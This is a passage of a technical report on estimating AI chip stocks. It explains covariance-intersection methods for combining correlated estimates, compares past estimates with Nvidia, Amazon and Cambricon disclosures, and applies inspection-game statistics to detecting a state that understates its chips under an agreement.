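In the first Hopper example, the two researchers' counts have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the typical sizes of p and q are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. At w = 0.5, the limit is 2 × (0.18² + 0.06²), or 0.072, whose square root is 0.27. The true standard deviation is 0.19 if the errors are independent and 0.24 if they are fully correlated. For the total, the standard deviation reaches the stated 0.38 under the worst correlation, so the rule does not overstate the worst case there.

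### What researchers have proved about optimality

For two estimates, this safe rule is no more cautious than it needs to be. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, 2015) proved that no other way of averaging two unbiased estimates can guarantee a smaller error if their correlation could be anything. The result holds whether error is measured by the trace, the determinant or any other measure that increases with the covariance matrix.

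The proof is geometric and uses ellipses to represent the uncertainty about two quantities. In the first Hopper example, one researcher's ellipse is narrow in the Hopper direction and long in the Blackwell direction, and the other's is the reverse, so together they form a cross. Someone who knew the correlation could calculate the best combination, and its ellipse would lie inside the overlap of the two. The best ellipses for all possible correlations fill the overlap between them. An ellipse guaranteed to hold for any correlation must therefore enclose the whole overlap, and the mathematician Kahan had already shown that this formula produces the tightest ellipses around it. The method is named after this overlap, or intersection.

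The formula extends to three or more estimates with weights that add up to one, and the result remains safe. But Reinhardt and colleagues found a case where the result may be wider than necessary. Three long, thin ellipses cross at equal angles and overlap in a hexagon. Covariance intersection gives a circle of radius 0.69 around the hexagon, although a radius of 0.58 would be enough. This suggested to them that a better rule may exist for three estimates, but they did not find one.

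Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, extended the proof to two estimates that each cover only part of what the researcher wants to know. This is common with chip counts, because one source may give only a total and another a breakdown. Suppose the second researcher's estimate of 4.6 million Hopper and 3.0 million Blackwell chips is combined with a report that gives only a total of 7.2 million, with a standard deviation of 0.3 million. Giving the total a weight of 0.4 changes the counts to 4.33 million Hopper and 2.97 million Blackwell. Hopper's standard deviation falls from 0.60 million to 0.44 million, while Blackwell's rises from 0.20 million to 0.25 million. A second report of a total can therefore add information after all, if the first estimate is a breakdown.

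### Separating the independent part

Complete ignorance about the correlation is rare. A researcher who has mapped the sources usually knows that some errors are unconnected, such as a mistake in one analyst's price list and a mistake in another's count of wafers. Split covariance intersection, also by Julier and Uhlmann, uses this knowledge. It divides each estimate's variance into a part d, whose correlation with the other estimate is unknown, and a part i that is independent. For a single number, the formula is

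1/u² = w/(d₁ + w i₁) + (1 − w)/(d₂ + (1 − w) i₂)

If both independent parts are zero, this is ordinary covariance intersection.

The source-error model's two estimates of Nvidia's chips show how much the split can help. Only the product mix and the analyst house affect both estimates, so their error variances go into d and the rest go into i. In squared percentage points, d = 89 and i = 136 for the revenue-based estimate, and d = i = 200 for the packaging-based one. The best w is 0.66.

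| What the researcher assumes | Combined error |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 12.0% |
| The calculated correlation of 0.43 | 14.2% |
| Unknown correlation in the shared part only | 14.2% |
| Unknown correlation throughout | 15.0% |

Here the split gives almost the same combined error as knowing the correlation would, because both shared sources of error push the two estimates in the same direction and in similar proportions. The researcher only has to decide which errors belong in which part, and can put the doubtful ones in d. If the estimates' own errors might also be related, moving them to d raises the combined error to 14.9%.

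*Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to errors that both estimates share to a known degree, and proves that it gives the smallest possible guarantee for two estimates. Suppose both researchers in the first Hopper example could have missed the same unreported shipments, and this common error has a standard deviation of 0.3 million for each generation. If the inputs are widened by that amount, ordinary covariance intersection gives 0.45 million for each generation. The extended method gives 0.40 million because it adds the common error only once, at the end.

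Researchers can also use the split when they can defend only an upper limit on the correlation. Cros and colleagues describe an earlier result for this case, in which an upper limit of 0.7 puts 70% of each variance in d and 30% in i. Combining two reports that each have a standard deviation of 0.8 million then gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.74 million.

### Inverse covariance intersection

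Another variant assumes a particular kind of overlap. In *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection* (Noack, Sijs and colleagues, 2017), both estimates contain the same earlier estimate, and each combines it with private data by precision weighting. The errors in the shared estimate and in the two sets of private data must be independent of one another. Nobody needs to know what the shared estimate was or how precise it was. The combined covariance matrix is

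C⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − (w A + (1 − w) B)⁻¹

The first two terms are what independence would give, and the third subtracts the most precision that the shared estimate could have contributed to both. In the first Hopper example:

| Rule | Combined estimate, millions | Standard deviation of each | Assumption about the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | (4.06, 2.94) | 0.19 | No common error |
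| Inverse covariance intersection | (4.01, 2.99) | 0.21 | One shared estimate, independent private data |
| Covariance intersection | (4.06, 2.94) | 0.27 | None |

Noack and colleagues proved that their rule, inverse covariance intersection, can always match or improve on the error that covariance intersection guarantees. They also simulated a network of ten sensors 50,000 times. Treating the estimates as independent severely understated the error. Neither covariance intersection nor the inverse rule understated it, and the inverse rule's error estimate was much tighter. An older rule called ellipsoidal intersection, which subtracts less, sometimes understated the error even when the estimates overlapped in the assumed way.

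The inverse rule also gives no improvement when the analysts are estimating a single number, because they might both have no private data, in which case the second report would add no information to the first.

Whether chip estimates fit the assumption depends on how analysts use a shared source. The assumption nearly holds when two analysts each start from a SemiAnalysis count and average in their own evidence. It does not hold when they divide different revenue figures by the same wrong price, because the price adds the same error to both counts and is not averaged with other evidence. If the assumption fails, the inverse rule can overstate precision. In the table's example, it gives a standard deviation of 0.30 million for the total, but the true one could be as high as 0.40 million.

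Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, studied errors of this second kind, where each estimate contains a common error of unknown size plus an independent one. They hoped that knowing this structure would allow a smaller guaranteed bound on the error, but called their results "disappointing". The best bound is no smaller than that of covariance intersection, although knowing the structure does help if the researcher uses other weights. This is the more relevant case for chip counts. Knowing that a common error exists is not enough, and the researcher also needs a limit on its size, which the split method can use.

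Ajgl and Straka also point out that the inverse rule can lose its guarantee if someone replaces the stated errors with larger ones. This is a problem for chip researchers, who often widen an interval to be safe. Covariance intersection keeps its guarantee when they widen the interval.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Covariance intersection protects only against unknown correlation. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that the method won't understate the combined estimate's error if neither input's error is understated. Trumpf and colleagues therefore prefer to describe such rules as preserving caution already present in the inputs.

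If both estimates share a bias that their error margins leave out, the combined estimate has the same bias, because the weights add up to one. The weights on the two Hopper counts are 0.9 and 0.1, so if both researchers overlooked the same 0.3 million chips, the combined count is also 0.3 million too low. This error is larger than the combined count's stated standard deviation of 0.27 million. The rule would protect against it only if the researchers had included it in their margins.

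The stated precision also doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are. If the second researcher had counted 7.6 million Hopper chips instead of 4.6 million, the combined standard deviation would still be 0.27 million. Before using the rule, it is worth checking whether the stated errors could explain the gap. Even if the two researchers' errors were perfectly negatively correlated, the difference between their Hopper counts would have a standard deviation of 0.8 million. A gap of 0.6 million is unremarkable, but one of 3.6 million would mean that at least one stated error is wrong.

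Covariance intersection gives needlessly wide intervals when the sources really are independent. *State Estimation* (2026) calls its results pessimistic because the rule cannot use independent information. Suppose four analysts with unconnected sources each estimate that a country holds 2.3 million H100-equivalents, with a standard deviation of 0.2 million, and the country declares 2.0 million. Averaging the estimates as independent gives a 90% interval of 2.14 to 2.46 million, which correctly casts doubt on the declaration. Covariance intersection gives 1.97 to 2.63 million, which includes the declared figure, so the discrepancy would go unnoticed. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* concludes that the correlation is worth measuring instead of only bounding.

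Cros and colleagues list applications that include robot mapping, cooperative positioning, image processing and monitoring vital signs. They don't list estimating chip stocks, though some chip researcher may have used the rule for that. Epoch AI combines the outside estimates of Huawei's production by judgment.

The rule needs each estimate's full covariance matrix, but published chip tables such as Epoch AI's give a separate interval for each chip model without the correlations between them. In the first Hopper example, each researcher's errors for the two generations were uncorrelated with each other. If a price error gave them a correlation of 0.8, the total's standard deviation could be 0.46 million instead of the stated 0.38 million.

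Doubling every variance in the two inputs would cover any correlation between the generations, but it would give the combined total a stated standard deviation of 0.54 million. Taking each generation's estimate from the researcher who knows it best gives a standard deviation of at most 0.40 million, so this simpler method is better when only separate intervals are available.

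## How past estimates compared with later company disclosures

The rules for combining estimates depend on each estimate's stated error being honest. Researchers can test this only when a company reveals how many chips it sold or made, which rarely happens. Five products allow some comparison:

| Product | Outside estimate | Published range | Company's figure | Did the estimate come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
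| Nvidia Hopper, through October 2025 | 4.3 million | None for the total | 4 million | No |
| Nvidia Blackwell, through October 2025 | 2.54 million | None for the total | 3 million | No |
| Amazon Trainium2, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 2 to 3 million | 1.4 million | Yes |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590, 2024 | 25,000 to 26,000 | None | About 25,000, implied by the annual report | Unclear |
| Nvidia H20, unsold in April 2025 | 600,000 to 700,000 | Same | $1.9 billion write-down | Unclear |

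Only the Trainium2 estimate clearly came with a range before the company gave its own number, and that number was far outside the range.

### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips

Jensen Huang put Nvidia's shipments at 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell dies, or 3 million Blackwell chips, in an October 2025 speech (transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October*). Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips for the same period. Its Hopper count is 7.5% higher than Nvidia's and its Blackwell count is 15% lower, but its total of 6.84 million is only 2% below Nvidia's 7 million.

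The total fits better because the model overestimated Hopper chips and underestimated Blackwell chips, as it would if it had assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. If the 300,000 extra Hopper chips all came from misassigned 2025 revenue, they would account for $7.7 billion at $25,600 each. That revenue would cover about 195,000 Blackwell chips at roughly $39,000 each, the average implied by Epoch AI's price ranges. Moving it would raise the Blackwell count to 2.74 million and close less than half of the gap. An average Blackwell price of about $36,000, which the price ranges allow, would close the rest.

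The better fit applies only to the number of chips. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, Epoch AI's estimates add up to 10.7 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's figures to 11.5 million. The model's total is 7% too low because it includes too many weaker chips and too few Blackwells.

Epoch AI's Hopper estimate also contains larger errors in revenue and price that mostly cancel in the chip count. Nvidia's presentation put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025), or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI's model estimates revenue at $126 billion, 26% more, but its average price of about $29,300 is also 17% higher, so its chip count is only 7.5% higher. Epoch AI suggests that the revenue gap could come from rounding, server sales or a weaker chip called the L40, which it doesn't count separately. One analyst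 had forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, so the L40 alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Rounding could explain the difference in the Hopper count, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million, but it cannot explain the difference in the Blackwell count. Epoch AI's 2.54 million Blackwell packages contain 5.1 million dies, which rounds to 5 million rather than 6 million. Epoch AI also points out that the chief executive of a listed company would probably round down, in which case the true gap is even larger.

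Huang was vague about which countries he had left out. He first said that the Hopper figure excluded "China and Asia", then that it covered "just the West", and finally that it excluded China. Epoch AI assumes that he excluded only China. If he also left out Japan or Taiwan, Nvidia shipped more than 7 million chips outside China, and the model's total is further off than it seems.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia's Blackwell figure falls within the model's margin of error, because Epoch AI gives intervals for single quarters and Huang gave a cumulative total. The upper end of each quarterly Blackwell interval is almost 1.4 times the lower end. If the quarterly errors are fully correlated, the 90% interval for the total is about 2.2 to 3.0 million. If they are independent and the entries are of similar size, it is about 2.4 to 2.7 million. Nvidia's figure could have been from 2.75 to 3.25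 million before rounding. That range is entirely above the narrower interval but overlaps the wider one, which suggests that the quarterly errors are correlated, or that the price ranges are too narrow or too high.

### Dies counted as chips

Huang's way of counting has caused confusion in press reports. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) repeated the figure of "6 million Blackwell units" without mentioning dies. It also reported that Nvidia expected to ship 20 million GPUs of the new generations, up from 4 million Hoppers. The 20 million are dies but the 4 million are packages, so the increase is from 4 million to 10 million packages, or 2.5-fold instead of fivefold.

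A researcher who added Huang's figures without converting them would get 10 million chips instead of 7 million and might conclude that Epoch AI had missed almost a third of Nvidia's shipments. The error in computing capacity would be larger, because the ratio of 2.5 H100s applies to a whole B200. Multiplying 2.5 by 6 million would give 15 million H100-equivalents for Blackwell alone, twice the correct figure.

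The problem will continue with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia would count dies instead of packages from Rubin onwards, and would call its first Rubin rack NVL144 although it has 72 packages, the same number as the Blackwell NVL72 rack.

### Amazon's Trainium2

In early January 2026, You and colleagues estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced "1.4 million chips landed". The estimate was 79% too high, and Amazon's figure was 30% below the bottom of the range.

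Amazon's figure is also approximate. According to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*, management said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call. Epoch AI notes that "landed" could mean either delivered or running, and that the number probably describes early February, not the end of December. It suggests an uncertainty of about ±10%. Even if the true number was 1.54 million, the top of that range, the January estimate was 62% too high.

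You and colleagues had started from two sites that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, at New Carlisle and Madison. They counted 1.3 million chips there and assumed that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI later reduced its count for the two sites to about 1.03 million, which makes it possible to separate the two mistakes:

| | January estimate | With the later site count and Amazon's total |
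|---|---|---|
| Chips at the two sites | 1.3 million | 1.03 million |
| The sites' share of all Trainium2 chips | 52% | 74% |
| Total | 2.5 million | 1.4 million |

The high site count inflated the total by 26%, and the low share inflated it by another 42%.

The excess at the sites came mainly from New Carlisle. Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 chips there by October 2025 and planned to have a million by the end of the year. You et al. acknowledged that they could not confirm the million, but reasoned that, because installation takes time, Amazon must already have bought the chips. Epoch AI now estimates that 714,000 were there in late December. Even that may be too high, since Converge Digest still described Project Rainier, Amazon's name for the Anthropic sites, as a 500,000-chip cluster in February, though it may have been repeating the October figure.

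Some evidence in January had pointed to a share well above half. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew by 150% in the third quarter of 2025, as the sites came online. If the sites caused all of this growth, they brought in 60% of that quarter's Trainium2 rental revenue. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic was the only large outside customer and used far more chips than Amazon's own services.

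However, You and colleagues cited Omdia's estimate that Amazon had deployed more than a million of its own AI chips in 2024. Most of these were probably older models, which would add to Amazon's computing capacity but not to its Trainium2 count.

The error affected every period, because the researchers estimated the total first and then spread it over time with the help of SemiAnalysis's growth figures:

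| Period | January estimate | Estimate after the disclosure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 500,000 | 300,000 | −40% |
| First half of 2025 | 850,000 | 450,000 | −47% |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,150,000 | 650,000 | −43% |

Anyone who had treated these three figures as independent would have expected their errors to cancel in part.

The new timeline puts deliveries by mid-2025 at 750,000 chips, but Epoch AI also estimates that the two sites alone had that many by then. That leaves none for the rest of Amazon or for the capacity Anthropic already had elsewhere, so either the site count is still too high or Amazon received its chips earlier than the timeline shows.

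### The forecast that looked too low

A packaging-based forecast had come much closer. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's wafer allocations to predict that Amazon's suppliers would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, or 1.4 million if they also used the wafers meant for Trainium3. You and colleagues knew of this forecast but thought it "now looks like an underestimate", because the two sites alone seemed to have 1.3 million chips. They used it mainly to argue that totals of 4 million or more were unlikely.

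After Amazon disclosed a total of 1.4 million chips, Epoch AI called Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1.1 million for 2025 "quite consistent" with that total. Subtracting 300,000 chips for 2024 from the 1.4 million leaves exactly 1.1 million. But the 300,000 is a rough estimate, and Morgan Stanley was forecasting production, which comes before delivery, so the match is only approximate.

Morgan Stanley's forecast deserved more weight in January because it did not depend on the two sites. SemiAnalysis's growth figures imply that production in 2024 was about a quarter of production in 2025, so Morgan Stanley's range corresponds to a total of roughly 1.4 to 1.75 million. The geometric mean of that range's midpoint and the 2.5 million estimate would have been about 2.0 million, which is still 41% too high but halves the error. One accurate forecast does not show that the method is reliable, and some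 forecasts of TSMC's total packaging capacity were far too low.

Comparing component demand with supply would not have exposed the mistake. In Epoch AI's component model, which uses the lower Trainium2 count, Amazon accounts for about 6% of the HBM market in 2025. The January estimate, which was almost double the correct count, would have raised this to about 11%. The four designers together would still have used only around 95% of the HBM supply and 93% of TSMC's packaging capacity.

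Epoch AI has since reworked the site-based calculation and gets 1.3 to 2.7 million, with a central estimate of 1.9 million. Amazon's 1.4 million is inside this range, at around the 9th percentile. But Epoch AI knew Amazon's figure when it chose the new inputs, so the range is not a successful prediction. It does show how much uncertainty the original range of 2 to 3 million left out. Epoch AI rightly had less confidence in its Trainium estimates than in any others, yet the original range spanned only a factor of 1.5, while most of Epoch AI's intervals span a factor of two.

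### Cambricon and the H20

Cambricon reported producing 127,673 chips in 2025, about 410% more than the year before. This implies 25,042 chips in 2024, and Epoch AI notes that outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s are close to that number.

Cambricon's production figure covers all its products, but the outside estimates cover only the Siyuan 590. The annual report implies that Cambricon sold 38,943 chips in 2024, and Epoch AI attributes 13,900 of them to small, cheap chips for edge devices. Unless those came from older stock, the production figure includes them, so Cambricon made fewer than 25,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024 and the close match between the estimates and the production figure is partly luck.

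Cambricon is more useful as a test of the revenue-based method, because it reports both revenue and units. After subtracting an estimated 7,200 edge chips, Epoch AI finds that Cambricon sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025 for 6.48 billion yuan. A researcher without the unit count would have had to guess the price:

| Price assumption | Price, yuan | Estimated chips | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price in 2024 | 46,560 | 139,000 | 26% too high |
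| Low end of reported market prices | 60,000 | 108,000 | 2% too low |
| High end of reported market prices | 80,000 | 81,000 | 27% too low |

The price rose 26% in a year, possibly because ByteDance received a large discount in 2024. Someone who reused the 2024 price would have applied that discount to every quarter of 2025.

The match between Epoch AI's count of unsold H20 chips and outside reports tests the estimated production cost. If those reports are right, the write-down implies a cost of $2,700 to $3,200 per chip. If the true cost was 15% below Epoch AI's estimate, the same write-down would cover about 700,000 to 820,000 chips, a range that barely overlaps with the reported numbers. The comparison can therefore detect large errors in production cost, provided the reports are independent of the write-down. It doesn't test selling prices, which affect the revenue-based counts far more.

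Reuters reported that Nvidia had 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, but this figure cannot serve as another check because Epoch AI uses it as an input.

### Disclosures that give no chip count

Nvidia's more recent statements are mostly about money. In March 2026, Huang said he expected at least $1 trillion of revenue from Blackwell and Rubin through 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Converting that revenue into a number of chips requires the same price assumptions that a researcher would want to test.

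Such totals can also include other products. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*, reported Nvidia's clarification that an earlier figure of $500 billion covered 2025 and 2026 and included networking equipment. Zuhair also wrote that Nvidia had already shipped 30% of it, which would be $150 billion. But Nvidia's total data centre revenue for the nine months to October 2025 was $131.4 billion, and Blackwell had brought in only $11 billion in the quarter before that period. The article also puts Blackwell revenue at $100 billion, so a researcher could not use the article to settle the Blackwell count.

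Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but Epoch AI has no estimate of their number to compare with this figure. AMD has said that its AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but did not give a count. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so some of Epoch AI's widest intervals cannot be tested directly.

### How a check becomes an input

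Epoch AI relied on Nvidia's Hopper figure when it raised its price assumptions after fixing the coding error in January 2026. The figure can therefore no longer be used to test Epoch AI's model, and the similarity between Epoch AI's estimate of 4.3 million and Nvidia's figure of 4 million is not independent confirmation.

Using the disclosure was reasonable because it is better evidence than most analysts' price reports. But a total isn't enough to identify which input was wrong. Huang's numbers imply an average price of $25,000, while the model gets roughly the right count by using a higher price and more revenue. If the mistake is in the revenue allocation, raising the price offsets it in past totals but creates an error in later ones. For example, 200,000 H200s sold at $25,000 each would generate $5 billion. At the model's average price of $29,300, the same revenue would imply only 171,000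 chips.

The Blackwell comparison is more informative because Epoch AI did not try to remove the 15% gap and does not list Nvidia's volume figure among its reasons for the Blackwell prices. However, Epoch AI could already have known Huang's figures when it produced the count, since the model includes revenue that Nvidia reported only after his speech.

On 23 March 2026, Epoch AI replaced its Trainium2 estimate with one based on Amazon's disclosure, lowering the count from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. The estimate now matches the disclosure because it is derived from it. The component model also uses this figure, and its 2025 volumes total 1.09 million chips. An outside estimate of Amazon's packaging or memory use is therefore now partly a check on Amazon's own statement.

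Researchers can still use a disclosure to test their model if they save a dated version before adjusting it. Epoch AI partly does this by still reporting its original figure of 2.5 million. Researchers can also adjust the model to one disclosure and test it on another, for example by fitting prices to the Hopper total and then predicting the Blackwell total. The best test is a forecast, with an interval, published before the company discloses its number. The forecast should be for the cumulative number of chips, because that is what companies tend to disclose.

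### What a few checks can show about 90% intervals

A handful of checks is too few to estimate reliably how often 90% intervals miss the true value. With five independent checks, the chance of exactly one miss is 33% if the intervals contain the true value 90% of the time and 36% if they contain it only 70% of the time, so observing one miss does little to distinguish good intervals from badly overconfident ones.

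The Trainium2 range from You and colleagues was not presented as a 90% interval. If we treat it as one on a logarithmic scale, Amazon's figure is about 4.5 standard deviations below the middle, which should happen only a few times in a million. This single miss is strong evidence that the range was too narrow. The miss does not show that Epoch AI's Nvidia intervals are equally poor, because those are based on reported revenue rather than a guess about what share of the stock two sites represent.

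Correlated errors make a long list of successful checks less impressive. Suppose a company discloses its shipments for ten quarters, and all ten figures fall within a researcher's 90% intervals. The table compares how likely this is if the intervals are accurate and if they really contain the truth only 70% of the time, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve:

| Correlation between quarterly errors | Chance of ten successes, accurate intervals | Chance of ten successes, overconfident intervals | Odds in favour of accurate intervals |
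|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 3% | 12 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 57% | 13% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 1.3 to 1 |

If one price error affects all ten quarters equally, the ten checks provide only as much evidence as one, whether the estimates pass or fail. A researcher with accurate intervals would occasionally miss all ten quarters at once, and readers should not count that as ten separate mistakes.

Physics has a much longer record of estimates that were later checked. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants with later, more precise ones. They found that scientists had consistently understated their errors, and compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people estimate uncertain quantities.

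In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with a stated error of 4. The modern value is 299,792, so he was off by about four times his stated error. Several measurements from the preceding years had clustered near his value, which made the stated error look justified, but all of them were too low.

Physicists could repeat their experiments with different equipment, and they still set their margins too narrow. Chip researchers often have to reuse the same few reports, so their intervals are probably too narrow too, unless they have allowed for shared errors. The size of the hidden error depends on the method, so the record from physics doesn't show how much to widen an interval. To include Amazon's figure for Trainium2, the range would have had to extend down from the central estimate by a factor of at least 1.8, while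 a factor of 1.2 upwards would have been enough for Blackwell.

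## When a party to an agreement controls the data

The errors in the Trainium2 and Blackwell estimates were unintentional. But a state that has agreed to limit its AI chips may want outsiders to get the number wrong, and it controls many of the records they rely on.

An analyst who misjudges a chip price does so unintentionally and may err in either direction, but someone who falsifies data chooses the size of the error and makes it in whichever direction hides chips. The falsifier can also introduce the error early in the supply chain, where several estimates draw on the same figure. Those estimates then share the error, as they would if they had all unintentionally repeated one report, but in this case someone has also altered the other records to match.

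### One false figure and four matching estimates

Suppose a state's only advanced foundry processes 50,000 logic wafers in a year and gets 40 working chips from each, or 2.0 million chips. The state declares 45,000 wafers. It then takes 10% off the packaging, memory and sales records as well:

| Record | True figure | Declared figure | Chips implied by the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 40 chips each | 50,000 | 45,000 | 1.8 million |
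| Packaging wafers, 16 chips each | 125,000 | 112,500 | 1.8 million |
| Memory stacks, 8 per chip | 16 million | 14.4 million | 1.8 million |
| Revenue, $20,000 per chip | $40 billion | $36 billion | 1.8 million |

Every route gives 1.8 million chips, which is 10% too few. If the state does the same every year, the estimated stock is also 10% too low. Researchers usually check a chip count by comparing the routes, but here the routes would agree, making the false total look well supported.

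The state could also falsify a single number, declaring all its wafers and memory truthfully but claiming that 200,000 working packages failed the final test. A foreign memory maker's sales records would match the declaration, because the state did buy 16 million stacks. If the true packaging yield was 97%, the declared yield would be about 87%. That is well below the 95–99% that Epoch AI estimates for most chips, but a state new to the process could plausibly claim it. Inspectors could check the claim by asking to see the 200,000 failed packages.

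### Adding the bias in full

Suppose analysts suspect that the state could be hiding up to 10% of its chips. They have three estimates, each centred on 1.8 million with an independent random error of 5%. The usual treatment of a quantity that could lie anywhere within 10% of zero is to divide by √3, which gives a standard deviation of 5.8%, and to add its square to the squares of the other errors. If the state is in fact hiding the full 10%, this works badly:

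| Treatment of the possible falsification | Typical 90% interval, millions | Chance of missing the true 2.0 million |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random error in each estimate | 1.67 to 1.93 | 89% |
| One random error shared by all three | 1.61 to 1.99 | 56% |
| A bounded bias, added in full | 1.71 to 2.09 | 6% |

The top row fails because averaging shrinks the suspected falsification along with the real random errors. The middle row avoids that mistake but still assumes that the state is as likely to overstate its stock as to understate it, and that it seldom falsifies the data as much as it could. A state that wants to hide as many chips as it can will always understate its stock by the largest amount possible.

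To add the bias in full, the analysts first calculate an interval from the random errors alone, with ends L and U. They then extend it to

L to U / (1 − B)

where B is the largest share of its stock that the state could be hiding. More estimates bring L and U closer together but leave B unchanged. In the example, the interval can never be narrower than 1.8 to 2.0 million.

Only the upper end of the estimate moves, because a state that is limiting its chips usually has no reason to claim more than it has. If an agreement set each party's later allowance as a share of its first declaration, states would have a reason to overstate their stocks, and the lower end would need a bound too.

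### The odds of detecting the shift

Suppose inspectors obtain one measurement of the stock that uses none of the state's records. Its standard deviation is 8%, or 160,000 chips, and the declarations have no random error. The inspectors accept a 5% chance of accusing an honest state, so they raise an alarm if the measurement exceeds the declared 1.8 million by more than 1.645 × 160,000, or 263,000. This puts the alarm threshold at 2.06 million. The measurement is centred on the true stock of 2.0 million, so it exceeds that threshold only about 35% of the time.

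The general formula for a 5% false-alarm rate is

detection probability = Φ(hidden share / σ − 1.645)

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement as a share of the true stock, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve number is below x. With a standard deviation of 4%, the alarm line falls to 1.93 million and the chance of detection rises to about 80%.

| False-alarm rate | Detection, standard deviation 8% | Detection, standard deviation 4% |
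|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 80% |
| 10% | 49% | 89% |
| 20% | 66% | 95% |

Halving the measurement error raises the chance of detection more than quadrupling the false-alarm rate does. Averaging four measurements with 8% error each would also give an 80% chance of detection, provided their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of sources is 1.6 and the chance of detection is only 47%. Random error in the declarations lowers the chance of detection slightly. With a single measurement, a 3% declaration error lowers it from 35% to 32%.

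Analysts can use the same calculation to help set B. Inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a hidden share of 3.29 standard deviations, which is 26% of the stock for the less precise measurement and 13% for the more precise one. A state that passes the test with the more precise measurement could still be hiding 10%, so the analysts should not set B much below 13% based on that test alone.

### Assuming the best-hidden falsification

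A state that plans to cheat can also choose where to hide the chips. *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) uses statistics and game theory to design inspections that account for this. In an inspection game, the inspector assumes that the other party will falsify in whatever way is hardest to detect, and picks the plan with the highest probability of detection in that case, called the guaranteed probability of detection. The methods come largely from nuclear accounting, in which plant operators report how much material they hold and inspectors check the reports with their own measurements.

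Suppose the state has two foundries that each make 1.0 million chips, and it wants to hide 200,000 in total. Inspectors can measure only one foundry, and they choose it by coin toss after the state has filed its declaration.

| How the state hides 200,000 chips | Detection, standard deviation 8% | Detection, standard deviation 4% |
|---|---|---|
| All at one foundry | 43% | 52% |
| Half at each foundry | 35% | 80% |
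| Guaranteed probability | 35% | 52% |

The state does better to spread the falsification thinly against the less precise measurement, but to put it all in one place against the more precise one and hope that the inspectors visit the other place. Inspectors who halved their measurement error and assumed an even spread would expect an 80% chance of detection but could count on only 52%. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a paper on inspection statistics, describes a related mistake that arises when inspectors check only a sample. Falsification makes their results more variable, so detection odds calculated as if nothing had been falsified "can be far too optimistic".

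A violation need not be certain of detection to be a bad bet. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, considers a state that gains d if it cheats successfully and loses b if inspectors catch it. Leaving aside false alarms, cheating does not pay if

detection probability > d / (b + d)

At 35%, the penalty must be almost twice the gain. At 80%, a quarter of the gain is enough.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish honest states too. If the gain from cheating is 1, the penalty for being caught is 2 and the loss from a false accusation is 1, then with the less precise measurement a cheating state loses 0.04 on average and an honest one loses 0.05, so cheating is slightly better. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can do better by announcing the false-alarm rate in advance and setting it just high enough that cheating no longer benefits the state. If the gain and the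 penalty are equal and the loss from a false accusation is a fifth as large, that rate is about 11% for the 8% measurement and 0.6% for the 4% one. Nobody knows what a hidden stock of AI chips would be worth to a state, so these results are a rough guide at best.

Even when an inspection is designed for the worst case, an alarm is a reason to inspect further before accusing anyone. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of the 1996 book, points out that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. If one state in twenty hides 10% of its chips and the rest are honest, only 27% of the alarms from the 8% measurement point to a cheater, and 46% of those from the 4% measurement.

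Another chapter, *Accountancy Verification* (1996), raises the question of whether inspectors should use the other party's data in their decision. For chip stocks, that depends on how they use it. Suppose the state claims that its declaration of 1.8 million is accurate to 2%, and the inspectors average it with their own measurement of 2.0 million, weighting each by its precision. The declaration gets 95% of the weight and the result is 1.81 million, so the state has in effect set the answer by claiming high precision. Inspectors can avoid this by testing the declaration against their measurement instead of averaging the two.

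### What a chip-producing state controls

All this depends on having a measurement that the state cannot shift. The main candidates differ in who holds the data:

| Source | Who controls it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry output and yields | The state's firms | Omitted wafers, invented failures |
| Customs records | The state | Missing or mislabelled shipments |
| Company filings | The state's firms and regulators | Figures changed or withheld on orders |
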